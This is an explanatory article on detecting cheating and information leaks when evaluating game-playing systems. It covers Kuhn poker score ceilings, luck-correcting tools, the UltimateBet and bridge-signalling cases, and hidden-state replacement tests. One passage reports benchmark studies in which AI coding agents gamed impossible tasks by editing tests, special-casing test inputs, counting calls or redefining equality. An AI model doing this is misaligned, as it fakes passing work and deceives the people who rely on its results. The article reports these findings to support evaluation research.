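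A player 1 who sees player 2's card can choose a different row for each opposing card. With a king, this player bets against the queen and checks against the jack, averaging 4/3 against each. The best results with a queen are −1 against the king and 4/3 against the jack. With a jack, they are −1 against the king and 0 against the queen. The mean over the six deals is 1/3. Picking the best move in each deal before averaging was an error in perfect-information Monte Carlo search, but a player who cheats by seeing the opposing card can play that way.

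The next table adds the case where only player 2 sees both cards. In the first and last columns of results, player 1 uses one of the honest equilibrium strategies, which is to always check first, then call a bet with every king, a third of the queens and no jacks.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Nobody sees | Player 1 sees | Player 2 sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | queen | 1 | 4/3 | 1 |
| king | jack | 4/3 | 4/3 | 1 |
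| queen | king | −4/3 | −1 | −4/3 |
| queen | jack | 2/3 | 4/3 | 0 |
| jack | king | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| jack | queen | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| average | | −1/18 | 1/3 | −2/9 |

Player 2 gains from seeing the opponent's card only when holding the jack, by always bluffing against the queen and never against the king. Seeing the opponent's card is therefore worth 7/18 of a chip per hand to player 1 but only 1/6 to player 2.

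Metzner and Zwillinger print different averages for these two cases, 7/18 and −2/3, because of arithmetic errors. In the first case, they count a called bluff as losing one chip instead of two. In the second, the rows of their table add up to −2/9, not −2/3, when player 1 uses the strategy above. They conclude that player 2 has more to gain from cheating an unsuspecting opponent, but the corrected figures reverse that conclusion.

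Their figures are correct for the case where the honest player knows about the cheating and adapts. Player 1 then averages +1/9 as the cheat and −1/9 as the victim. A player 2 who knows that player 1 can see the cards stops bluffing with the jack and calls two thirds of bets with the queen. But these changes also help an honest player 1, who could bet every king, check everything else, fold a queen or jack to any bet, and average 1/9. The cheat therefore wins no more than an honest player could against the same opponent, so nobody could detect the cheating from the score alone.

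### How many hands it takes

Luck can keep an honest player above the ceiling for a while. Under the fair play in the table, one hand in Kuhn poker has a standard deviation of about 1.18 chips. The *standard error*, the typical distance between an average over n hands and the true average, is 1.18/√n. A player 1 who sees every card has an expected excess of 7/18, and this equals three standard errors when

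n = (3 × 1.18 / (7/18))² ≈ 83.

An honest player scores that far above the ceiling by chance about once in 700 attempts. Smaller leaks take more hands to detect, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the excess. Half the excess takes four times as many hands.

| Access to the other card | Expected excess per hand | Hands to reach three standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| player 1, every hand | 7/18 | 83 |
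| player 2, every hand | 1/6 | 449 |
| player 1, one hand in ten | 7/180 | 8,247 |

These are the points at which the *expected* excess reaches the threshold. After 83 hands, about half of the cheating players would still be below it because of bad luck. The evaluator would need a little over 200 hands to catch 95% of them. A score below the ceiling doesn't rule out a leak, since a poor player with a leak may score no better than a good player without one.

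### Three other explanations for a high score

A weak opponent raises the highest average score an honest player can earn. Suppose player 2 folds every queen to a bet and, after a check, bluffs with every jack. Player 1 can exploit this by betting every jack, checking every king and queen, and calling any bet that follows. Over the six deals, player 1 earns 1, 2, −2, 2, −2 and 1, an average of 1/3, which is exactly what the cheat earned against an equilibrium opponent.

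The evaluator can supply an equilibrium opponent in a small game, but only an approximate one in a large game. If the best honest reply to the opponent's actual strategy wins ε more than v, the ceiling is v + ε, and the evaluator should measure any excess above that. Against the Monte Carlo program that called every bet with a queen, the honest ceiling is +1/6 rather than −1/18.

Faulty game software can have the same effect without revealing any cards. If a shuffling program gave player 1 the king in 6 hands out of 11, and the queen and jack equally often in the rest, an honest player could average 1/3. Counting the cards dealt would expose this fault. The evaluator should also check that the two players' winnings add up to zero, since a scoring error might credit one player with chips that the other did not lose.

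The third explanation is selection. Kimberg (2002), in *Multiple Comparisons and Poker Results*, considers a stranger on an internet forum who reports spectacular winnings. Readers should ask how many other players would have posted if they had done as well. An honest break-even player has a 2.3% chance of finishing at least two standard errors ahead, but the chance that at least one of 100 such players will do so is 90%. Kimberg recommends dividing the acceptable rate of false alarms by the number of players. For a 5% rate, the threshold rises from 1.64 standard errors for one player to 3.3 for 100 and 3.9 for 1,000.

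The stricter threshold is practical when the leak is large. In Kuhn poker, the cheating player 1 would reach 3.9 standard errors after about 140 hands. Knowing how many comparisons to count is harder, because the players who did badly may have gone unnoticed. An evaluator can avoid this problem by excluding the hands that raised the suspicion and testing the same player on new ones. The evaluator should fix the number of new hands in advance, because checking the total after every hand makes it more likely that the score will pass the threshold by luck at some point.

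### Removing luck from the result

Large poker games need many more hands than Kuhn poker. In 2015, the program Claudico played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals and lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets). Poker players consider that a huge margin, but *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. The paper's own games between programs had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds per hand. At that level, Claudico's loss comes to about two standard errors.

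One remedy is to replay the same cards with the players in each other's seats, which works with programs because they need not remember the first game. Billings and Kan point out in *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions* that the two games soon stop being comparable. If one player folds where the other continued, the rest of the longer hand has no counterpart in the other game.

Another remedy is to subtract the luck of the deal. In Kuhn poker, the "nobody sees" column shows what each deal is worth to player 1 under fair play. For each hand, the evaluator can calculate

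corrected result = result − (worth of this deal − average worth of all deals).

A player 1 who holds the king against the jack and wins 1 chip gets a corrected result of 1 − (4/3 + 1/18) = −7/18, because an average player would have won more with those cards. If the deals are fair, the corrections average zero over many hands however the players play, so the expected score is unchanged, but the standard deviation under fair play falls from 1.18 to 0.47. The cheating player 1 would now reach three standard errors after about 14 hands, although the error estimate is rough with so few. The correction would also help distinguish the biased shuffle from cheating, because an honest player who received too many kings would fall back to −1/18, while a cheat would still score noticeably higher.

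Billings and Kan developed DIVAT, the Ignorant Value Assessment Tool (the D stands for Darse Billings), for two-player limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed. After a hand, DIVAT uses all the cards to estimate how much each decision gained or lost compared with a baseline, a reasonable betting sequence that applies the same rules to both players. The difference between the players' totals estimates the difference in their skill. The tool is called "ignorant" because the baseline leaves out much of the context, such as what a player has learned about the opponent. Zinkevich and colleagues later proved that DIVAT's long-run average still matches the players' real winnings.

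An earlier version of the tool compared each decision with what the player would have done if all the cards had been visible. Billings and Kan give the example of a player with a pair of kings who bets at the end of a hand, not knowing that the last card has just given the opponent the best possible hand. The tool penalised this bet even though it was reasonable. A player could avoid all such penalties only by violating the independence condition, so this standard is no use for judging honest play.

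AIVAT corrects for the luck of the deal and, if the evaluator knows one player's strategy, also removes the luck in that player's random choices and averages over all the cards that player might have held. Burch and colleagues tested it on a million hands of no-limit hold'em between two copies of the same program. It reduced the standard deviation from 25.96 chips per hand to 8.10, so an evaluation needs about a tenth as many hands for the same precision.

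However, AIVAT can hide the cheating that an evaluator is looking for. It averages over the hands the known player could have held, which assumes that the opponent would have bet the same way against each one. That assumption is false if the opponent can see the known player's cards.

Suppose player 2 sees both cards in Kuhn poker. Player 2 bets every king, checks every queen, and bluffs with the jack only when player 1 has the queen. Player 1 uses the strategy from the table and averages 0 after such a bluff. But AIVAT would also include the hand in which player 1 holds the king, calls and wins 2, as if player 2 would have bluffed there too, so it would put player 1's average at 1. With accurate estimates of what each position is worth, AIVAT's overall figure for player 1 would be −1/18 per hand, the value of a fair game, while player 1 was actually losing 2/9. Correcting only for the deal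 avoids this error because it requires no assumptions about how the players behave.

These methods also let the evaluator choose how to estimate what each position is worth, and that choice can distort the result. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, adjusted these estimates after seeing the data from 10,000 hands that the poker program Pluribus had played against professionals. By minimising the variance, they made all 14 players, including Pluribus, appear to win more than 2 big blinds per hand. Players consider a tenth of a big blind per hand an immense win rate, and poker players cannot all win against each other. Kim and Sandholm also produced overwhelming statistical evidence that a player was winning, and equally strong evidence that the same player was losing. Evaluators should therefore fix their estimates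 before they look at the hands under investigation.

When used properly, methods that adjust for luck can reverse the conclusion suggested by a raw score. Pluribus finished its match against five professionals at a loss, but the luck-adjusted results showed that it had played better than they had.

### UltimateBet: a suspicious score and a confirmed leak

A case at the online poker site UltimateBet shows how this reasoning works when nobody knows the exact ceiling. Players came to suspect a high-stakes account called NioNio. According to HeraldNet's *Cheating plagues online gambling sites* (2008), which carried a *Washington Post* investigation, David Paredes lost $70,000 to NioNio in July 2007. NioNio had made one improbable bet after another and still won most hands. Paredes did not suspect cheating until he compared notes with another player who had also lost to the account, and the two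 analysed their recorded hands.

*Net sleuths spot poker site cheat code* (Goodin, 2008) reports that the poker account NioNio had made $300,000 in 3,000 hands and won 13 of 14 recorded sessions. Michael Josem, an Australian poker player, compared the account with 870 others with at least 2,500 recorded hands. He calculated that an honest player would be less likely to get such results than to hit a one-in-a-million jackpot on four consecutive days, a chance of one in 10²⁴.

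Selection cannot explain a probability that small, because even the luckiest of a million accounts would have had only a one in 10¹⁸ chance of such results. The calculation rules out luck for an ordinary player but is less conclusive for an extraordinarily skilled one. NioNio's reckless style made great skill an unlikely explanation, though only access to the site's software could settle the question.

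UltimateBet learned of the suspicions in January 2008. Card Player's *Owner of UltimateBet Confirms Security Breach* (2008) reproduces the owner's timeline, in which investigators found abnormally high winning statistics in February and then discovered unauthorised code that revealed opponents' face-down "hole" cards during play. The code belonged to an old auditing system. The owner said the players behind the accounts had not used their advantage in every session.

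The regulator, the Kahnawake Gaming Commission (2008), fined UltimateBet $1.5 million for failing to prevent and detect the fraud. According to Gaming Intelligence, the commission's final decision confirmed that the cheats had used one account to view the hole cards through illicit software on the site's servers. They then used that information to play through other accounts. The commission counted 23 accounts with 117 usernames and found that the cheating lasted from June 2003 to December 2007. UltimateBet refunded $22.05 million to players.

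The company had access to the winning statistics throughout. Its officials told the *Post* that the figures "should have been flagged for investigation", but that the accounts received less scrutiny because they had VIP status.

### Ceilings for guesses and for impossible tasks

The same reasoning applies to tests without an opponent. For each information set I, the best honest system chooses the answer with the highest expected score, so

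ceiling = Σᵢ P(I) × maxₐ E(score | I, a).

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the tosses are independent, and a system has no other information, its best strategy is to guess heads every time. It will then be right 70% of the time on average. Guessing heads only 70% of the time, to match the coin, would lower its average accuracy to 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). A system that gets 160 of 200 guesses right (80%) is about three standard errors above the 70% ceiling. It may have seen the results, or the coin may be more biased than the evaluator believes.

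A mathematics question determines its answer, so the formula gives a ceiling of 100% and no score can be too good. Programming tests have the same problem, but an evaluator can lower the ceiling by making the task impossible.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) adapts two existing sets of programming tasks, LiveCodeBench (self-contained problems) and SWE-bench Verified (faults from real software). Each task has a written specification and tests that check the program's output. Zhong and colleagues used a language model to change the tests so that they contradicted the specification. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong. For example, a program must count certain integers between 10 and 20, and the correct count is 2, but the altered test requires 3. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both the correct answer and the wrong one.

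The instructions tell the agent to follow the specification, so an honest agent should score zero. To check the altered SWE-bench tests, Zhong and colleagues discarded any task if either the original human repair or the unrepaired code passed its altered tests. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They could not do this for LiveCodeBench because it has no standard solutions. The final sets had 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks in each version.

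OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests, or wrote programs that recognised a test's input and returned the expected value. Others counted the test's calls to their program and changed the answer on the second call, or redefined "equals" so that a comparison always succeeded.

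Instructions made a large difference. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's pass rate was 92% under the loosest prompt and 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting agents stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gave the LiveCodeBench problems to 20,111 agents and, in every condition, told them to write "ABORT" if they could not complete the task as specified. The instructions also banned special treatment of test inputs.

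These passes reveal shortcuts, mostly grader gaming rather than leaks. The agents in ImpossibleBench could read and edit the tests by design, so the expected values were not privileged information. To look for a leak, an evaluator would hide the altered tests. An agent that still returned the false value of 3 would probably have found it through some channel. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate fell almost to zero. Most of the remaining passes seemed to come from programs written flexibly enough to satisfy unexpected tests, so the honest ceiling is slightly above zero even when the tests are hidden.

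The pass rate on impossible tasks also doesn't measure the share of ordinary passes that come from shortcuts, because ordinary tasks can be solved honestly. Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more often on the impossible versions of easier tasks than on those of harder tasks.

Newer models still take these shortcuts. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, took them at a rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when the prompt discouraged them. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, the same kind of prompt reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6%. A warning in the prompt therefore does not guarantee honest scores, and an evaluator who relies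 on one should test its effect on the model being evaluated.

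## Do the system's choices change with facts it cannot see?

An evaluator who controls the game can look for a leak without knowing what an honest player could score. The evaluator repeats the same situation several times, keeping the permitted information fixed and changing only the hidden card. An honest player cannot react to the change, so a player whose choices follow the hidden card violates the independence condition, whether it wins or loses.

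### The hidden-state replacement test

Good players often randomise, so a single difference between two runs may be chance. The test therefore needs repetition and a way to judge the result:

1. Choose a decision and record everything the system has legitimately observed up to that point.
2. Choose two hidden states, A and B, that the rules allow with those observations.
3. Fix the number of trials and put equal numbers of As and Bs in a random order that the system cannot find out.
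4. For each trial, start a fresh copy of the system, set the game software to the scheduled hidden state, deliver the recorded observations, and note the action the system takes.
5. Measure how much the actions differ between the A trials and the B trials, for example by subtracting one betting rate from the other.
6. Repeat that calculation for every other way of assigning the same numbers of As and Bs to the trials. The *p-value* is the share of all assignments, including the real one, that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

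The last two steps are a *permutation test*. If the system ignores the hidden state, it would have taken the same actions under any order of As and Bs, and the real order is one of many equally likely ones. The p-value is therefore exact even with very few trials, and the evaluator doesn't need to know how the system randomises. When there are too many orders to list, a large random sample is enough.

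Each trial needs a fresh copy of the player, because a player that remembers how earlier trials ended could legitimately adapt to them. The test must also update the hidden state everywhere the live game would store it. In Kuhn poker, if player 1 holds the jack and the test changes player 2's card from the queen to the king, it must also change the undealt card from the king to the queen. Otherwise, a program that peeks at the undealt card will pass the test.

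Replaying a recording of the observations can hide a leak. Suppose the game server responds slightly more slowly when the opponent has a king, and the player has learned to use the delay. A recording has the same delays in every trial, so the player's choices no longer change with the card. The evaluator should instead have the game software generate new messages from each hidden state and compare them. If the messages or their timing differ in a way the rules do not allow, the evaluator has found the leak without examining the player's actions.

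Some programs always make the same choices in the same situation, and others do so once the evaluator fixes their random numbers. For these programs, one trial per hidden state is enough, because any difference in their choices is a violation. It is still worth running one hidden state several times first to check that the program repeats its choices.

### Ten hands with a jack

Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker can see the opponent's card and, when holding the jack, always bets against the queen and never against the king. The evaluator deals this player the jack ten times, five against the queen and five against the king.

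| Player 2's card | Bets | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| queen | 5 | 0 |
| king | 0 | 5 |

There are 10! / (5! × 5!) = 252 ways to choose which five of the ten hands had the queen, and only one of them puts all five bets in hands with the queen, so the p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004. This one-sided figure is appropriate if the evaluator predicted in advance that a leak would produce more bets against the queen. Without that prediction, the opposite pattern would have been just as suspicious, so the p-value doubles to 1/126.

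Six hands of each kind would give a probability of 1/924, which is already stricter than the three-standard-error threshold. The cheat's score was expected to reach that threshold only after 83 hands. Much of the reduction in hands comes from dealing the jack every time, which the evaluator is free to do, because the leak affects the choice most with that card.

The replacement test can catch a cheat who scores no better than an honest player. In Kuhn poker, a cheating player 1 does no better than an honest one when player 2 knows about the cheating and adapts. In the equilibrium that Metzner and Zwillinger computed for that case, player 1, when holding a jack, bets a third of the time if player 2 has the queen and never if player 2 has the king. With 24 hands of each kind, the evaluator would expect eight bets against the queen and none against the king, a difference with a p-value of about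 1/500.

Detecting a system that only rarely uses its leak takes many more trials. Suppose player 1 normally bluffs with one jack in five, but in a certain share of hands looks at the opponent's card and bets only against the queen. The last column of the table gives the number of hands needed for the expected difference to reach three standard errors.

| Share of hands in which player 1 looks | Bets against queen | Bets against king | Hands of each kind |
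|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 60% | 10% | 12 |
| 1 in 10 | 28% | 18% | about 310 |
| 1 in 100 | 20.8% | 19.8% | about 29,000 |

If a program uses the leak a tenth as often, detecting it takes roughly a hundred times as many hands. A program that used the leak only when the pot was unusually large would pass every test on ordinary hands, no matter how many the evaluator ran.

The test detects whether a program uses the hidden card, so it would miss a program that receives the card and always ignores it. Only an inspection of the program's inputs would reveal that exposure. The evaluator should choose decisions where knowing the card would change the best move, because a program with the king will call a bet whether or not it can see the other card.

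### Noninterference in computer security

Computer security researchers call the same requirement *noninterference*. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines one group of users as not interfering with another if nothing the first group does with a certain set of commands affects what the second group can see. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) restates this as a comparison of two runs. The first run includes every user's actions, and the second leaves out those by users who must not influence a particular observer. The system is secure if, for every sequence of actions, the observer gets the same output from both runs.

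Goguen and Meseguer's definition excludes leaks in which people work out unauthorised information from information they are authorised to have. The independence condition excludes these leaks too.

Detecting a violation of noninterference requires comparing two runs, because the definition concerns whether public results change when only secret values do. In *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2014), Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues automated this comparison for simple simulated computers that label each piece of data as secret or public. Their software generated pairs of programs that differed only in secret values, ran each pair, and checked whether the public results matched.

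The first faulty design failed on programs of four instructions. Each program wrote a public 1 to a memory location determined by a secret number. It never copied the secret into public memory, but an observer could learn the secret from the position of the 1. A game program would have a similar fault if the opponent's card affected how long its search ran, and therefore which move it chose, even though none of its inputs contained the card.

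Hriţcu and colleagues' best methods quickly found examples that exposed more than 45 faults. Success depended heavily on generating suitable programs, much as testing with the jack reveals a leak that testing with the king would miss. They also found that checking individual steps of a run could be much more effective than comparing only the final results. Similarly, an evaluator of a game program can compare the probabilities the program gives to each move, if the developer makes them available. A single pair of runs would then show a change from 19.8% to 20.8%, whereas detecting it by counting bets would take tens of thousands of hands.

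Their basic definition covers only pairs of runs that both finish normally. A program that crashes only when the secret is 1 would satisfy the definition but still reveal the secret. In the replacement test, evaluators should therefore count crashes and timeouts as actions instead of discarding those trials.

### Why logs alone are harder

Evaluators often have only logs of games that somebody else ran. They can test whether the system's actions correlate with the hidden cards, but they have to compare only cases with the same permitted history. Otherwise, honest play can also show a correlation, because the opponent's bets can reflect the hidden cards and the system responds to those bets, as in the earlier false alarm over player 2's calls.

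Statisticians call this a test of *conditional independence*. It checks whether the action is independent of the hidden state, given the whole permitted history. When the same histories recur, the evaluator can proceed as before but shuffle the hidden cards only among hands with identical histories. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this a *local permutation test*. It suits Kuhn poker, whose 12 information sets would each recur many times in a log of a few thousand hands.

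In larger games, a history may never occur twice. An evaluator can group similar histories together, but this can make an honest player appear to be cheating. Suppose an opponent bets either 50 or 60 chips, choosing 60 with 70% of strong hands and 30% of weak ones. An honest player calls every bet of 50 and folds to every bet of 60. If the evaluator puts both bet sizes in one group, they will find that the player folds 70% of the time against strong hands and 30% against weak ones, even though it is responding only to the size of the bet.

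Even with well-chosen groups, no test can solve the problem in general when Z is continuous, as with timings or other measurements that can take any value. Shah and Peters (2018) proved this in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. If a test wrongly rejects conditional independence at most 5% of the time, whatever the true relationship between the variables, it will also detect any real dependence at most 5% of the time, no matter how much data the evaluator collects. That is no better than ignoring the log and raising the alarm at random in 5% of cases.

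The dependence can be hidden inside Z, the observations the system is permitted to use. Suppose a log records the time of each bet to many decimal places, and the distant decimals happen to encode the opponent's card. An honest player could use them, because the timing is a permitted observation, and would then act exactly like a player who sees the card through a leak. A finite log could not distinguish the two, so a test that almost never flags the honest player cannot often detect the one using the leak. The evaluator may reasonably dismiss the hidden code as absurd, but that judgment rests on an assumption about the game rather than on the data.

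Practical tests rely on such assumptions. Shah and Peters proposed predicting both the action and the hidden state from the history, and then checking whether the errors in the two predictions go together. For hand i, the evaluator calculates

rᵢ = (action − predicted action) × (hidden state − predicted hidden state),

with each action and hidden state written as a number, such as 1 for a bet and the strength of the opponent's hand. An average of r far from zero suggests a leak, provided both predictions are good enough. With n hands, the product of their mean squared errors must shrink faster than 1/n. If both predictions ignore the size of the bets in the example above, the honest player will fail this test as well. The test can also miss a leak that makes a player bolder after some histories and more cautious after others, since the two effects can cancel.

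He, Pogodin and colleagues argue in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) that Shah and Peters's theorem does not explain why popular tests fail so often with real data. They studied another widely used test, which nearly includes Shah and Peters's test as a special case, and found that errors in the predictions from Z play a key role in false alarms. The settings needed to detect real dependence also tended to produce more false alarms.

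### How randomising avoids the problem

The theorem applies to tests that must remain valid for every possible relationship between the history and the hidden state. In the replacement test, the evaluator sets that relationship by holding the history fixed and assigning the hidden state at random. Each state then has a known probability of one half, and the history cannot contain a clue to the assignment. Shah and Peters note that conditional independence is testable when the distribution of one variable given Z is known.

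This test works even if every history in the evaluation is different. The evaluator can replay each history twice, once with a weak hidden hand for the opponent and once with a strong one, and keep the pairs in which the system acted differently. If the system ignores the hidden hand, each difference is equally likely to go in either direction. If ten differences all go in the predicted direction, the p-value is 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024.

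An evaluator who has only logs can't set the probabilities of the hidden cards, but can sometimes calculate them. If the opponent is a program with a known strategy, the evaluator can calculate the probability of each hidden card from the program's bets, as in the earlier example where the king had a probability of 3/4. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses such probabilities to shuffle the data so that more plausible rearrangements come up more often.

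Suppose player 1 checks a queen in two hands, each against a different opponent, and faces a bet both times. The first opponent bluffs with a third of jacks, so there is a 3/4 chance that the bet comes from a king. The second bluffs with every jack, so a king and a jack are equally likely. In the log, the first opponent had the king and the second had the jack. That arrangement has a relative weight of 3/4 × 1/2, and swapping the two cards gives 1/4 × 1/2. The shuffle should therefore leave the cards unswapped three-quarters of the time.

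If the probabilities are only estimates, the test will raise more false alarms than intended. Berrett and colleagues proved an upper limit on this excess, which depends on how inaccurate the estimates are. The method is most attractive when the opponents are programs the evaluator can rerun, and least attractive when they are people whose habits the evaluator has to guess.

### Likelihood ratios and prior odds

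The probability that a program with a p-value of 1/252 is honest depends on how common leaks are, and it can be much higher than 1 in 252. Suppose one poker program in 10,000 reads its opponent's card, and an evaluator runs the ten-hand jack test on all 10,000. The leaking program bets all five jacks against the queen and none against the king. An honest program that bets half its jacks at random has a 1/1,024 chance of doing the same. If all the honest programs play that way, about ten of them will also produce this pattern, so only about one in 11 programs with the pattern has a leak.

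The mistake of treating the probability of the evidence given innocence as the probability of innocence given the evidence is known as the *prosecutor's fallacy*. Boonstra and Meester (2025), in *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes*, avoid it by comparing two hypotheses and then taking into account how plausible each was beforehand:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

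The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. In the example, it is 1 divided by 1/1,024, or 1,024. The *prior odds*, the odds of a leak before the test, are about 1 to 10,000, so the *posterior odds*, the odds after it, are about 1 to 10. If the evaluator repeats the test and gets another perfect result, the ratio rises to 1,024², and the odds become about 105 to 1 in favour of a leak. The evaluator can overcome low prior odds by running more trials. An honest program that bluffed at any other fixed rate would be even less likely to produce the pattern, so the ratio would be higher.

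### An alleged signalling code in bridge

Investigators of human players usually cannot rerun the game. Boonstra and Meester examined a bridge case in which the evidence had to come from recordings. In bridge, two pairs of partners compete, and each player's hand is initially hidden from the other three. Partners may signal to each other through which card they play, but not through how they place it on the table.

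The European Bridge League accused Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes of breaking this rule at the 2014 European Championships, and the players denied it. The league alleged that when one of them led the first card of a hand, he placed it vertically if he held an ace, king or queen in that suit and horizontally if he didn't.

Boonstra and Meester used 85 leads, of which 83 matched the alleged code and 45 were horizontal. Under the hypothesis that the players used the code, they assumed that each lead followed it with probability p, which allows for mistakes. For p = 0.9,

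P(data | code) = 0.9⁸³ × 0.1² ≈ 1.59 × 10⁻⁶.

Under the alternative, each player placed cards horizontally with some fixed probability q, regardless of the cards he held. Since nobody knows q, Boonstra and Meester averaged over all its possible values:

P(data | random) = ∫₀¹ q⁴⁵(1 − q)⁴⁰ dq = 45! × 40! / 86! ≈ 4.03 × 10⁻²⁷.

Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 4 × 10²⁰. The paper gives 4 × 10¹⁹, a tenth of that. The difference may come from the number of matches. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Fulvio Fantoni & Claudio Nunes v. European Bridge League* (2018) reports 82 matches in 85 leads, and 82 would give 4.4 × 10¹⁹. However, the court's figure is for a slightly different version of the code, in which certain leads from a suit with only one card were also vertical.

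The ratio depends less on the value of p than on how the cards are classified. It peaks at about 2 × 10²² when p is 83/85, then falls to zero at p = 1, because perfect signallers would have produced no mismatches. With p = 0.9, each lead that changes from a match to a mismatch divides the ratio by nine. Ten such changes would divide it by about 3.5 billion, but it would still be around 10¹¹.

The choice of alternative can matter even more, as in Boonstra and Meester's other case. In 2017, the Houston Astros baseball team used a camera to steal the opposing catcher's signs and banged a rubbish bin to tell the batter which kind of pitch was coming. Against the New York Yankees, there were 85 bangs over 267 pitches, and 201 of the pitches matched a simple code. Boonstra and Meester calculated a likelihood ratio of 3.4 × 10³⁰. They assumed that innocent noise would produce a bang on at most 10%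 of pitches, because bangs had been much rarer earlier in the season. If the innocent rate could take any value, as in the bridge calculation, the same formula would give only about 10⁸. The rest comes from the unusual number of bangs, not from how well they matched the pitches.

For the bridge case, the prior odds depend on how likely cheating by card placement was in the first place, ψ, and on the number of useful codes a pair might have chosen, M. If all the codes are equally likely,

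prior odds = ψ / (M × (1 − ψ)).

With ψ = 1/1,000 and M = 1,000, the prior odds are about one in a million, and the corrected likelihood ratio raises them to about 4 × 10¹⁴ to 1. Boonstra and Meester conclude that the evidence would probably convince anyone who did not rule out cheating from the start. But their two hypotheses omit some possibilities, such as an innocent habit that happened to depend on the cards, and the ratio does not measure how plausible such a habit is.

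Dividing by M also addresses the complaint that investigators tested the code on the same data in which they found it. A long enough search will find some code that fits any sequence of leads. An expert for the players illustrated this with a rival code in which a vertical card meant an ace and a 4, or a king, or a five-card suit without a jack, or a lead by Nunes from a one-card suit. Boonstra and Meester would give such an arbitrary code very low prior odds.

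Testing the code on new leads is a simpler remedy, and the league did that too. It combined seven matches that had not been used in the original discovery with recordings from a 2013 tournament. By its count, all 33 vertical leads came from suits with an ace, king or queen, but only one of the 46 horizontal leads did. If the placement was random, the league calculated, the probability of this result was 1 in 5.5 × 10²⁰. As with the ten jack hands, the calculation counts all the ways to choose which 33 of the 79 leads were vertical, and only 34 of them fit the code this well.

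### How the court ruled

The league had banned each player for five years and barred them from playing as a pair for life. In January 2018, a majority of the court's three-member panel set that decision aside on the players' appeal. The majority found that the league had not proved the code to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction", a standard between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

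The majority did not trust the data behind the calculations. At least 15 leads could count as diagonal, and the league's strictest analysis used only 69 of 104 leads because it excluded every card that wasn't close to vertical or horizontal. The panel thought these exclusions could only raise the match rate. It also found the videos of the 2013 tournament too poor to show how the players had placed some of the cards. These doubts concern the numbers entered into the likelihood formula, so no ratio calculated from those numbers can resolve them.

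The majority also doubted that the code was useful. The players' expert had identified hands in which the supposed code would have added nothing, and others in which a partner who understood it would have played differently. A match between the cards and their placement could show at most that the information was available to the partner. To show that he used it, the league would have needed evidence that his later play depended on the placement, beyond what he could infer from his own cards and the permitted signals. If the partner were a program, an evaluator could test this by replaying the hand with the card turned and checking whether the program played differently.

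The panel said the league had not proved its case, but that this did not mean the players were innocent. It added that more consistent and reliable data might lead to a different outcome in a future investigation.

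## Do language models in hidden-information games see only their own side?

A conventional poker program receives its cards as tables of numbers, but a language model receives them as text. Apart from what the model learned in training, that text is its only information. The *harness*, the software that writes the text and passes the model's replies back to the game, therefore determines how much each player sees.

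Hidden state can reach the player in three main ways:

- One model writes the lines of every character, so its prompt contains every character's secrets.
- Each player has its own model, but all the models read one shared conversation history, which includes private notes and messages.
- A player calls a tool to look up the state of the game, and the tool returns all of it instead of the part that the player may see.

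An evaluator can start by checking whether the prompt reveals an opponent's hidden card. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses a prompt short enough to read in full for a three-player version of Kuhn poker with 20 cards. It contains the rules, the model's own card, its chips, the betting so far and a question about which card one opponent most likely holds. The evaluator can also check the model's answers, because betting rarely narrows 19 unseen cards down to one. A model that kept naming the right card would almost certainly have seen it.

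### One model that writes both sides

The clearest measurement of how much full information helps comes from *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024), though the models it used are now long out of date. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B on SOTOPIA, a platform where two characters with private goals and secrets hold a conversation. In "script" mode, one model saw everything and wrote the whole conversation. In "agents" mode, a separate copy of the model played each character and saw only that character's information. "Mindreaders" mode also used separate copies, but each copy saw the other character's goal and secrets too.

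Zhou and colleagues ran 450 conversations per model in each mode. GPT-4 then rated how well the characters had achieved their goals, from 0 to 10.

| Mode | Writers | Both sides' secrets visible | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agents | one per character | no | 6.95 | 7.49 |
| mindreaders | one per character | yes | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| script | one for both | yes | 8.44 | 8.40 |

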